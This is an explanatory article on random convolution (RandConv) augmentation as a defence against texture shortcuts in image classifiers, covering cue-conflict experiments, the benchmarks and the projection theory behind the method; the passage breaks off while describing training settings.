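# Random Convolution and Texture-Randomising Augmentation as a Defence Against Texture Shortcuts in Image Classifiers

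## What is a texture shortcut?

A texture shortcut is a rule learned by an image classifier that relies on texture, predicts the labels well on the training images, and fails when textures change. For example, a classifier can learn to recognise objects by their surfaces (fur, bark, wrinkled skin) and then fail on drawings or paintings, where the surfaces look different. Researchers use random convolution to counter this weakness. It passes each training image through a small filter with random weights, which changes colours and surface detail but leaves outlines roughly where they were. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed the method for image classifiers, under the name RandConv, in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*.

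### Classifiers, convolution layers and augmentation

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "elephant" or "guitar". It receives the image as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. The classifier computes the label from these numbers using its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training sets the weights. The classifier produces a label for an image, a loss function measures how wrong that label is, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. This process repeats over thousands or millions of labelled images.

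Most of the classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose main building block is the convolution layer. A convolution layer slides a small filter over the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products to get one pixel of the output. For example, a filter one pixel high with the weights −1, 0, 1 fits in three positions on a row of grey pixels with the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200. The outputs are 0, 190 and 190. The output is zero where all the pixels under the filter are dark and large where they change from dark to light, so this filter detects edges. Other weights would blur or brighten the row.

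On a colour image, the filter also covers all three colour channels, so a filter three pixels high and three wide has 27 weights. A layer usually has many filters, and each produces its own output grid. The next layer slides its filters over those grids, so a value deep in the network depends on a larger patch of the original image than a value near the start. In an ordinary CNN, training sets the filter weights.

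Labelled images are expensive, so researchers use data augmentation to get more training examples from the ones they have. They alter the images and keep the labels, which means assuming that whatever they altered should not affect the label. When they mirror an image, they assume that left and right do not matter, which is true for elephants but not for the letters b and d. With random convolution, they assume that colour and fine surface detail do not matter.

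### Shortcuts and distribution shift

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle labelled images, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, meaning they contain the same kinds of image in the same proportions. We therefore can't tell from a good score which rule the classifier has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer predicted the label, because it had learned where stars appear and nothing usable about what they look like.

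At least three rules fit those training pictures: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the classifier to use shape, but nothing in the training data marks it as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Their examples from real applications include a classifier that recognised cows on grassland but failed on cows elsewhere, such as on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

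Shortcuts become apparent under distribution shift, when the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, on 200 object classes. It mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs, but 63.9% of paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions of the same classes.

Researchers call each kind of image, such as photographs or sketches, a domain. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, worked on domain adaptation, in which the classifier has labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain during training. Domain generalisation is stricter, because the classifier sees nothing from the target domain before the test. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*,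 argue that this is the more valuable problem, since for some targets, such as sketches or a particular style of art, there may never be enough images to train on. Single-source domain generalisation is stricter still, because all the training images come from one domain. Xu and colleagues chose this setting for RandConv because collecting data from several sources, such as medical centres, can be difficult and expensive.

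### Texture, shape and colour

Texture is the local appearance of a surface, meaning its repeated patterns and fine detail. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it more formally as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", which means that one patch of the region has much the same mix of light, dark and pattern as the next. Elephant skin and a shelf crowded with bottles both fit this definition, but a single bottle does not.

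Shape is the spatial arrangement of contours. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) distinguish global shape (the outline of the whole object, such as an elephant's silhouette) from local shape (the form of its parts, such as the curve of a tusk). They treat colour as independent of both shape and texture. Xu and colleagues instead count colour as part of texture, so converting a photograph to greyscale removes some of its texture by their definition but none by Burgert's. The difference matters because an augmentation can help by changing only colour.

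The elephant example also shows what a texture shortcut does. Nearly every photograph of an elephant contains a large area of grey, creased skin, unlike photographs of guitars and houses. A classifier that has learned "grey creased skin means elephant" will score well on its training photographs and on any held-out photographs like them. But a line drawing of an elephant has no skin texture for this rule to use, even though it includes the trunk, ears and outline, and a child would name the animal at once.

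A real network comes close to this caricature. When Geirhos and colleagues gave ResNet-50 an image showing only elephant skin, it assigned 81.4% probability to "Indian elephant". For an ordinary photograph of a cat, its top answer was "tabby cat", at 71.1%. They then combined the two into an image of the same cat covered in elephant skin, and the network's top three answers were "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan".

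Training most likely settles on such a rule because the rule is sufficient for the task. ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which these networks train, can largely be solved from small patches. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that can only use evidence from small squares of the image and cannot relate one square to another. A BagNet using squares of 33 by 33 pixels ranked the right label among its top five answers for 86.4% of the images, and one using squares of 9 by 9 pixels did so for 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted ResNet-50. These results show that local evidence is highly informative on ImageNet, but they don't fully establish that texture is, because a 9-pixel square can contain a fragment of contour even though it is too small for the outline of an elephant.

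### The cue-conflict experiment

The finding that started this line of work comes from the same 2018 study, which Geirhos and colleagues presented at a conference in 2019. They first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and edge drawings, and people recognised both far better than CNNs did. But CNNs tend to do badly on any images that differ greatly from their training images, so the failure did not prove that they depended on texture. The team needed images with the statistics of natural photographs in which shape indicated one class and texture another.

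They made these with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes, including bear, bicycle, bottle, cat, elephant and keyboard. The textures came from 48 images, three per class. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many of the same object together. The team kept only source images that all four tested networks classified correctly, because a mixed image is uninformative if the network cannot recognise its texture even by itself.

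Pairing every shape image with every texture image would have given 7,680 combinations, too many for one sitting, so the team generated five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these images, the shape and texture came from the same class, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. The team excluded these from the analysis because their shape and texture did not conflict.

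Ten people took part in this experiment. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. Participants received neutral instructions to click on the category they saw, with no right or wrong answer. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, received the same images, and the team mapped the networks' 1,000 possible labels onto the 16 categories.

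The usual summary of the results is a single number, the shape bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, write it as

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

where *n*ₛ counts the answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the answers that match the texture. Suppose a classifier sees 100 conflict images and gives the shape class for 24, the texture class for 56 and some unrelated class for 20. Its shape bias is 24 / (24 + 56), or 30%. The 20 unrelated answers drop out of the calculation.

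| Observer | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

When people chose either the shape or the texture class, they almost always chose the shape. All four networks favoured texture, though AlexNet, the oldest, did so only moderately. In one control, Geirhos and colleagues told a new group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture, and that group still showed a substantial shape bias. A deeper network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, had a texture bias similar to that of the same network trained on ImageNet, so the effect is not specific to ImageNet. Cruder conflict images, silhouettes filled with a texture from another class, produced a weaker texture bias in the networks, and the team considered these images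 much harder to interpret. They also conceded that many of the main conflict images seemed hard to recognise, for both people and networks.

The team concluded that the preference for texture comes from the training data rather than the network's design, because ResNet-50 came to favour shape after training on stylised images, which are photographs repainted in the style of random paintings. Later researchers therefore set out to change the textures in training images, expecting classifiers to rely on shape and cope better with new domains. Others now dispute the interpretation of the experiment. Burgert and colleagues argue that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and Kim and colleagues argue that the stylised images give unstable measurements.

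### The test sets

Work on random convolution relies on a few public image collections, which do not all test the same thing. Moving from photographs to sketches removes colour and most texture, while adding noise or fog to a photograph leaves the object's own surface underneath. A gain on one of these tests is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a gain on the other.

Five of the collections contain the digits 0 to 9. The sizes of the first three below come from *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

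- MNIST: 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square.
- MNIST-M: MNIST digits blended over patches of colour photographs, with 59,001 training and 9,001 test images.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers, often with clutter around the digit, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing.
- SYNTH: 500,000 digits generated from Windows fonts, with varying position, background, stroke colour and blur, according to *Enlarging Discriminative Power by Adding an Extra Class in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020).
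- USPS: handwritten postcode digits, which *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes as white on solid black, like those of MNIST.

The other collections show objects.

- PACS: 9,991 images that Li and colleagues gathered from four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch) in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.
- ImageNet: more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes; as Hendrycks and colleagues note, its annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings".
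- ImageNet-Sketch: 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each ImageNet class, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, found through image searches for "sketch of" the class name and then cleaned by hand.
- ImageNet-R: the 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes on which Hendrycks and colleagues measured the 63.9% error above.
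- ImageNet-C: ImageNet's validation photographs under 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, score a classifier by its mean corruption error, which sets its errors against AlexNet's on the same corruptions: AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

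## What does a random convolution do to an image?

For a random convolution, the program draws random weights, applies them to an image and discards them without ever training them. The same photograph of an elephant might therefore come out orange and blue at one point in training and dark green at another, with the trunk and ears still in the same places. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to programs that play video games and control simulated robots, using filters that were always three pixels wide. RandConv (Xu and colleagues) uses filters of several sizes.

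### The steps

RandConv makes a new image as follows:

1. Draw a filter size *k* from 1, 3, 5 and 7, each with the same probability.
2. Draw the weights. The layer has three filters, one for each channel of the new image, and each filter covers *k* × *k* pixels in all three colour channels. This makes *k* × *k* × 3 × 3 weights, which come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1/(3*k*²).
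3. Slide the three filters over the image, with extra pixels around the border to keep the output the same size as the input.
4. Use the three output grids as the red, green and blue channels of the new image, and keep the old label.

A variant then blends the new image with the original. Nothing else happens to the pixels, and no step treats bright and dark values differently, so the operation is linear, meaning that the output for a sum of two images is the sum of their outputs. *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) therefore classes RandConv as a random linear intensity transformation.

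Photo-editing software also uses convolution, for example to blur or sharpen a picture, but it applies the same two-dimensional filter to the red, green and blue channels separately, so a red ball stays red and a grey photograph stays grey. The filters of a convolution layer cover all three channels at once, so red in the input can contribute to green in the output, and a grey photograph comes out coloured. A photo-editing filter three pixels wide has 9 weights, while the RandConv layer of the same width has 81.

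### Why the weights shrink as the filter grows

The variance 1/(3*k*²) keeps the new image in roughly the same range of brightness as the old one. Each output value is a sum of 3*k*² products, and with weights of a fixed size this sum would grow with the filter. RandConv therefore uses smaller weights in larger filters:

| Filter size *k* | Products per output value | Weights in the layer | Standard deviation of the weights |
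|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 75 | 225 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 147 | 441 | 0.08 |

Training programs usually standardise pixel values first by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Xu and colleagues assume that the standardised values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of one weight and one pixel value then has variance 1/(3*k*²). The weights are independent and have mean 0, so the variances of the 3*k*² products add up to 1, the same variance as the input, even where neighbouring pixels are alike.

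This holds only on average, and single draws can differ a great deal. In an evenly grey area, where every value under the filter equals *x*, each output channel equals *x* times the sum of its filter weights. This sum follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the filter size. In half of all draws the sum is negative, so light grey areas become darker than dark grey ones in that channel. In about 8% of draws it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the channel loses at least nine tenths of the contrast between grey areas. The three channels have independent weights, so all three lose this much contrast in only about one draw in 2,000.

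Later users of the method have had to correct for this variation. *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization and Joint Training from Multiple Source Domains* (2025), a study of heart scans, stacks several random layers and reports large variation in their immediate output. It therefore blends the output with the original scan and then rescales the result. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) also rescales each augmented scan, so that the sum of its squared pixel values matches that of the original.

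### An example with single pixels

The smallest filter covers one pixel, so it cannot blur or sharpen anything. It computes three new colour values from the three old ones and does the same at every pixel. Suppose that the program draws these nine weights:

| | Red in | Green in | Blue in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red out | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Green out | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Blue out | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

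As an example, pixels A and B are similar reds from the same object, and pixel C is a blue from the background. For simplicity, their values run from 0 to 1 and are not standardised. The new red value of pixel A is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.41, and the same method gives the other values.

| Pixel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.41, −0.21, 0.19) |
| B | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.32, −0.12, 0.18) |
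| C | (0, 0.2, 0.9) | (0.10, 0.21, −0.61) |

The negative values cause no difficulty, because a classifier that trains on standardised images receives negative numbers anyway.

The distance between two colours is the square root of the sum of their squared differences in the three channels. Before the convolution, A was 0.14 from B and 1.28 from C. Afterwards, the distances are about 0.13 and 0.96. The convolution has changed all three colours, but the two red pixels still resemble each other and differ clearly from the background, so the boundary between object and background has not moved.

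These weights preserve some boundaries less well. A dull yellow pixel (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) and a black one (0, 0, 0) start 1.2 apart, nearly as far apart as red and blue, and end about 0.32 apart. The outline of a yellow object on a black background would remain, but with only about a quarter of its original contrast.

Random convolution always gives two pixels of exactly the same colour the same new colour. Lee and colleagues relied on this for a puzzle in which the player must collect coloured keys and open the matching doors. The colours change, but a key and its door still match, so a program can learn to match them without relying on any particular colour.

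### The argument that outlines stay

Xu and colleagues extend this reasoning from single pixels to larger filters. They define a basic shape as a cluster of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and local texture. An object can be one such shape or several, such as the wheels, body and windscreen of a car. The windscreen has an outline because two places within it look alike, while a place on the bonnet looks different. An operation that roughly preserves these similarities also preserves the shapes.

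To make this precise, they take the patch of the image under the filter and write its values as one long list, or vector. A patch from a 3 × 3 filter has 27 values, and in general it has *d* = 3*k*². The layer turns this list into the three colour values of one new pixel:

**g** = **Up**

Here **p** is the patch, **g** is the new pixel and **U** is a table of random weights with three rows and *d* columns. Mathematicians call this a random linear projection. For any two patches **p**₁ and **p**₂, the quantity of interest is the ratio between their distance after the projection and their distance before it:

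*r* = ‖**Up**₁ − **Up**₂‖ / ‖**p**₁ − **p**₂‖

The double bars stand for length, calculated as for the colours above. In the example, *r* was 0.90 for the two red pixels and 0.75 for red and blue. If *r* were the same for every pair of patches, the projection would scale all distances by the same factor, and every patch would keep its nearest neighbours. Xu and colleagues call an operation shape-preserving if *r* is roughly the same for most pairs.

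Their Theorem 1 limits how much *r* can vary. It considers *N* patches, a projection to *m* outputs (three for RandConv) and weights with standard deviation σ. The proof is short:

1. Take the difference between two patches and divide it by its length. The result is a list of *d* numbers whose squares add up to 1.
2. Multiply this list by one row of **U** and add up the products. The weights are independent and normal with variance σ², and the squares add up to 1, so the sum is also normal with variance σ².
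3. Do this for all *m* rows, square the results, add them up and divide by σ². By definition, the sum of the squares of *m* independent standard normal numbers has a chi-squared distribution with *m* degrees of freedom. Hence *r*²/σ² has this distribution.
4. Allow each pair of patches a tiny probability of falling outside the limits. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so if each has a failure probability of 2ε/(*N*(*N* − 1)), the probability that any pair fails is at most ε.

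The upper limit is σ times the square root of the value that a chi-squared variable exceeds with the probability in step 4. The lower limit has the same formula, but uses the value that the variable falls below with that probability.

Step 3 implies that the distribution of *r*/σ for a given pair depends only on the number of outputs, not on the patches' contents or size.

A set of 1,000 patches has 499,500 pairs. With ε = 0.1, each pair may fall outside a given limit with a probability of about one in five million. For three outputs and σ = 1, Xu and colleagues then obtain a lower limit of 0.01 and an upper limit of 5.8. Each limit holds with probability at least 90%, so both hold with probability at least 80%.

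They also measured the ratio on real images. They took 3 × 3 patches at 1,000 locations in each of 1,000 PACS images, drew a new table of weights, calculated *r* for every pair, and dropped the lowest and highest tenths. The remaining 80% lay between 0.56 and 2.87, again with 90% confidence at each end.

These figures are for weights with a standard deviation of 1. RandConv's weights for a 3 × 3 filter have a standard deviation of 0.19, which turns the range of 0.56 to 2.87 into about 0.11 to 0.55. This scales all distances equally, so it doesn't affect shape or the ratio between the two ends of the range, which is what matters.

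### How much does the theorem guarantee?

The strict limits are too loose to guarantee that any outline remains, because the upper limit is 580 times the lower one. The theorem guarantees that two patches on either side of a boundary stay more different after the convolution than two patches within the object only if they differed more than 580 times as much to begin with, and hardly any boundary in a photograph is that sharp.

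A high ratio exaggerates small differences, so faint grain on a wall might become visible speckle. A low ratio makes different surfaces look alike and can erase the boundary between them. At a ratio of 0.01, the boundary would be practically invisible.

The measured range is much narrower, with an upper end about five times the lower. In the example above, blue was nine times as far from red as the second red was, so any two ratios from this range would preserve that order. The range is narrower mostly because the measurement leaves out the most extreme fifth of pairs, while the theorem covers all 499,500. For a single pair with σ = 1, the chi-squared distribution puts the central 80% of ratios between 0.76 and 2.50, without any reference to photographs. The range on real images is slightly wider because Xu and colleagues took a cautious value across images. The simulation is therefore poor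 evidence that natural images are especially well suited to random convolution.

The same distribution gives a more direct answer to the question of how often one draw puts two distances in the wrong order, so that a patch ends up more similar to its neighbour across the boundary than to its neighbour within the object. If the two differences are geometrically at right angles, meaning that they involve unrelated changes in the pixel values, the probability depends only on how unequal the distances were at the start:

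| Larger distance ÷ smaller distance, before | Draws that reverse the order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 9 | 0.2% |

Random convolution should therefore keep a strong outline, such as an elephant's against the sky, in nearly every draw, but it will lose a weak one, such as the same elephant's against grey rock, more often. Each draw applies the same filters to the whole image, so edges between the same two colours tend to weaken together. For example, filters that turn grey-brown and grey-green into nearly the same colour weaken every edge between those two colours and may leave all the others intact.

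The small number of outputs is the reason for these losses. The theorem is a relative of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984 which shows that a random projection can preserve all the distances among a set of points if it has enough outputs. Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from a standard formula for how many are enough:

outputs ≥ 24 ln *n* / (3ε² − 2ε³)

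In this formula, *n* is the number of points and ε is the permitted relative error. For 1,000 points and an error of 50%, it gives 332 outputs. Rojo and Nguyen reduce such figures by 13% to 30%, which still leaves more than 200 outputs, compared with three in RandConv.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to RandConv, because a 3 × 3 patch contains only 27 numbers and a layer with 27 outputs could copy them. Jain (2026) accounted for this in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proving that the number of outputs needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of three quantities: the number of values in each point, the number of points minus one, and log(2 + ε²*n*)/ε². A filter of size 1 takes in three values and returns three, so it has as many outputs as it could need. It can still weaken some contrasts, as the yellow and black pixels showed,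 but it almost never merges two different colours completely. The larger filters reduce 27, 75 or 147 values to three, so many different patches produce exactly the same output pixel.

Points that are not arbitrary can need fewer outputs than the worst case. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) cites several results in which the number of outputs depends on statistical properties of the data. Image patches are not arbitrary, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so three outputs may preserve more of the differences between patches than the general formulas suggest. Theorem 1 does not take this similarity into account.

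Identical patches produce identical output pixels, so an area of uniform colour stays uniform whatever filter is drawn. Random convolution can weaken the boundary between two such areas, but it can't move the boundary by more than the width of the filter or create a new one in the middle of a uniform area.

### Filter size and the smallest shape preserved

Where the whole filter lies inside an area of uniform colour, the output is a single colour. Near a boundary, the filter covers pixels from both sides and the output is a mixture. If the boundary is a straight vertical line, a filter *k* pixels wide straddles it in *k* − 1 positions, so the sharp line becomes a band *k* − 1 pixels wide. The band is two pixels wide for *k* = 3 and six for *k* = 7, while for *k* = 1 the line stays sharp. Because the weights are random, the colours need not change smoothly across the band, which can contain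 bright or dark fringes that were not in the original.

A shape much larger than the filter keeps a recognisable form because these bands do not reach its interior. But when a shape is smaller than the filter, every filter position that touches it also covers some of its surroundings. A single bright pixel on a black background, for example, becomes a mirrored copy of the filter, a small square of random colours. The pixel's position is still roughly visible, but its form is not. The filter size therefore sets the size of the smallest shape that random convolution preserves.

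Whether something counts as shape or texture therefore depends on the scale. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a triangular area paved with cobblestones. A small filter alters the surface of each stone but largely keeps its outline. A large filter distorts the stones too but keeps the triangle. At that scale, the stones are part of the triangle's texture. RandConv draws a new filter size each time so that the training images include changes at several scales. *RaFL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses random filters for a different purpose, to compare a reconstructed image with its target, but also notes that a single filter size works at only one spatial scale.

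A filter's size is fixed in pixels, so the same filter can badly damage a small image but leave a large one almost unharmed. In *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, Choi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained on digits 32 pixels wide and on PACS images 224 pixels wide. A filter of size 7 spans more than a fifth of the digit image, which is wider than many pen strokes, but only 3% of the PACS image. As the filter grew, accuracy on new domains dropped sharply for the digits and much less for PACS. They attribute the drop to large filters distorting the image's content and creating artificial patterns.

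Choi and colleagues also tested whether pixels far from the centre caused the drop in accuracy with larger filters. They multiplied the random weights by a bell-shaped profile, which shrinks the weights near the edge of the filter and leaves the central ones almost unchanged. Accuracy then fell less as the filter grew. This fits the explanation above, since a large filter with small outer weights behaves much like a small filter. They then replaced the single large filter with a small one applied repeatedly.

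Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger filters add little on digits. They trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits, used random convolution on about half of the training images, and tested the network on four other digit collections:

| Filter sizes in training | Average accuracy on the four collections (%) |
|---|---|
| No random convolution | 53.5 |
| 1 | 70.6 |
| 1, 3 | 70.8 |
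| 1, 3, 5 | 71.2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 71.3 |

Extending the pool beyond size 7 brought the average back to 70.6%. All the averages with random convolution lie within one percentage point of each other, and several varied by about that much between training runs, so the ranking of the filter pools is uncertain. Going from no random convolution to a filter of size 1 produced nearly all of the gain on these digits. Such a filter changes colour and contrast but leaves every pattern of lines and dots in place, so Burgert and colleagues would not count its effect as a change of texture.

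The digits are a special case because MNIST is greyscale and most of the other collections are in colour. But small filters also appear in work on other images. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* stacks four random layers and uses only filters of size 1 or 3.

### Patterns that a single filter cannot replace

Random convolution changes an image's colours and fine texture but preserves patterns larger than the filter, so the name "texture randomisation" overstates its effect. If a zebra's stripes are each 20 pixels wide, even the largest RandConv filter fits inside one. The middle of every black stripe therefore comes out in one colour and the middle of every white stripe in another. The stripes might become green and purple, with blurred or fringed edges, but their number and positions stay the same. A classifier could still recognise the zebra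 by its stripes, but not by their being black and white.

More generally, a single random convolution can reweight the patterns already in an image, but it cannot add new ones, such as spots or brush strokes on a plain wall. Any image is a sum of regular waves of light and dark, and the spatial frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats over a given distance. *Muon-C* (Qing and Li, 2026), a study of how to train convolution layers, shows that a convolution acts on each frequency separately. It can make a wave stronger or weaker, shift it sideways and change its colour, but it cannot change the wave's spacing or direction.

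At each frequency, RandConv mixes the three colour channels using a table of nine numbers. With a filter of size 1, this table is the same for all frequencies, so the layer only recolours the image. With a 3 × 3 filter, the table changes gradually from low frequencies to high ones. With a 7 × 7 filter, it can change much faster, so two waves of similar spacing can come out with quite different strengths, colours and positions. This changes complicated surfaces such as fur or elephant skin the most, because they combine many waves and their appearance depends on how the waves line up. Simple, evenly spaced stripes consist of only a few waves and usually remain stripes, even if they are narrower than the filter.

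The artificial patterns that Choi and colleagues observed are compatible with this limit. A sharp edge or bright dot is a sum of waves of many frequencies that cancel out everywhere else. A large random filter changes the waves' strengths and positions, so they no longer cancel completely and leave fringes and speckle nearby. An even surface far from any edge has no such waves, so it stays plain.

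A single output pixel holds only a small part of the information in the patch it came from, but neighbouring filter positions overlap, and the surrounding pixels hold much of the rest. In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved that the factors by which a convolution layer can stretch or shrink an image are exactly those of the small tables, one for each frequency. The proof treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined. A random table of nine numbers shrinks some colour mixtures a great deal but has practically no chance of removing one completely. Anyone who knew the weights could therefore calculate the original image, including its texture, from the new one, apart from rounding errors.

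The convolution's weights change from draw to draw, and the classifier does not receive them. The creases in an elephant's skin leave some trace in every new image, but its colour and strength vary, while the elephant's outline stays in nearly the same place.

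## How does training on such images weaken a texture shortcut?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to use features that predict the labels. If textures vary from draw to draw while outlines stay the same, texture should predict the label less well and shape should become relatively more useful.

### A toy case

Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of elephant and guitar images and can use only two cues to tell them apart. Texture indicates the right class in 95% of the training images and shape in 85%. If the two cues are wrong independently of each other, they disagree in 18.5% of the images, and texture is right in 77% of those. The classifier therefore makes the fewest training errors by always following texture, and this reliance on texture is a texture shortcut.

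Now give half of the images new textures, chosen without regard to the label. In these images, texture points to the right class only half the time, so over the whole training set it is right in

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

of the images. Shape is still right in 85%. When the cues disagree, shape is now right in 68% of cases, and the classifier makes fewer errors by following it. Shape takes the lead once about 22% of the images have new textures.

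Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) ran a very similar experiment in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then swapped the labels of a quarter of the images, so that shape predicted the label 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. After ordinary training, the network scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. When they changed the hue at random and shifted the digits slightly, it scored 72.1% on the training images and 74.1% on the test images, almost the 75% that shape alone allows.

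Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with photographs and random convolution. Their 10,047 training images showed bright dogs and dark cats, while the test images showed dark dogs and bright cats. ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, scored 95.0% on the training images and 40.3% on the test images, which is worse than guessing. With random convolution, its test score rose to 84.4%. Random filters often reverse light and dark, so brightness barely predicts the species. The shortcut here was brightness and colour, so the result may not carry over to surface patterns such as fur.

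### Where the toy case is too kind

The toy case replaces textures, whereas random convolution filters the existing ones, so the result still depends on the original. Wide stripes, for example, keep their spacing under every filter. If the filtered texture indicates the right class in 75% of the altered images, texture is right in 85% of the whole training set, and shape is no more reliable than texture.

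A network may also learn to tell altered images from unaltered ones, since few photographs show a green and purple elephant. It could then use texture in the unaltered half and shape in the altered half, and would classify 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 85% = 90% of the training images correctly. Shape alone would give 85%, so training favours keeping the shortcut for images that look unaltered. Such a network might do well on sketches, if it treats them like altered images, but still fail on an ordinary-looking photograph with a misleading texture.

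Another result from the dog and cat experiments fits this explanation. Lee and colleagues also inverted the pixel values with a probability of one half, which turns a photograph into a negative. The test score averaged only 47.1%, with a large spread between runs, even though inversion makes bright and dark animals equally common in both species and so should make brightness alone useless. The network could probably detect a negative and reverse its brightness rule. This would be much harder with random filters, which change an image in far more ways.

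Another assumption in the toy case is that training settles on the more reliable cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the image). They made images of a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. In simpler synthetic data, this bias grew with network depth, and linear models showed little of it. Texture usually covers far more pixels than an outline, so a network might keep using texture even at 72.5%.

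Random convolution may also reduce availability, because each new random filter makes the same surface look different. In tests on bird images, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was more available when it correlated more strongly with the true label. Weakening that correlation could therefore also make the shortcut less available, although neither study tested random convolution.

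The toy case is too pessimistic about altering only a small share of the images. With 10% altered, it predicts that texture still leads shape by 90.5% to 85%. But when Xu and colleagues altered 10% of their MNIST digits with filters of size 1, they got most of the gain that came from altering half. Average accuracy on the other digit collections was 69.2% with 10% altered and 70.6% with half altered. MNIST has no colour, so the altered digits were probably the only images from which the network could learn that colour doesn't matter. It could learn this from a few examples, without texture and shape competing as cues.

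### The training recipe

RandConv has three settings that affect these problems: the fraction of unaltered images, an optional blend with the original, and a consistency loss.

#### Unaltered images

RandConv leaves each image unaltered with probability *p*. Xu and colleagues chose *p* = 0.5, while Lee and colleagues used 0.1, which worked best in their video game experiments. It makes sense to include some unaltered images in training because the classifier will be used on such images. Lee and colleagues also say that training only on altered images can make learning harder.

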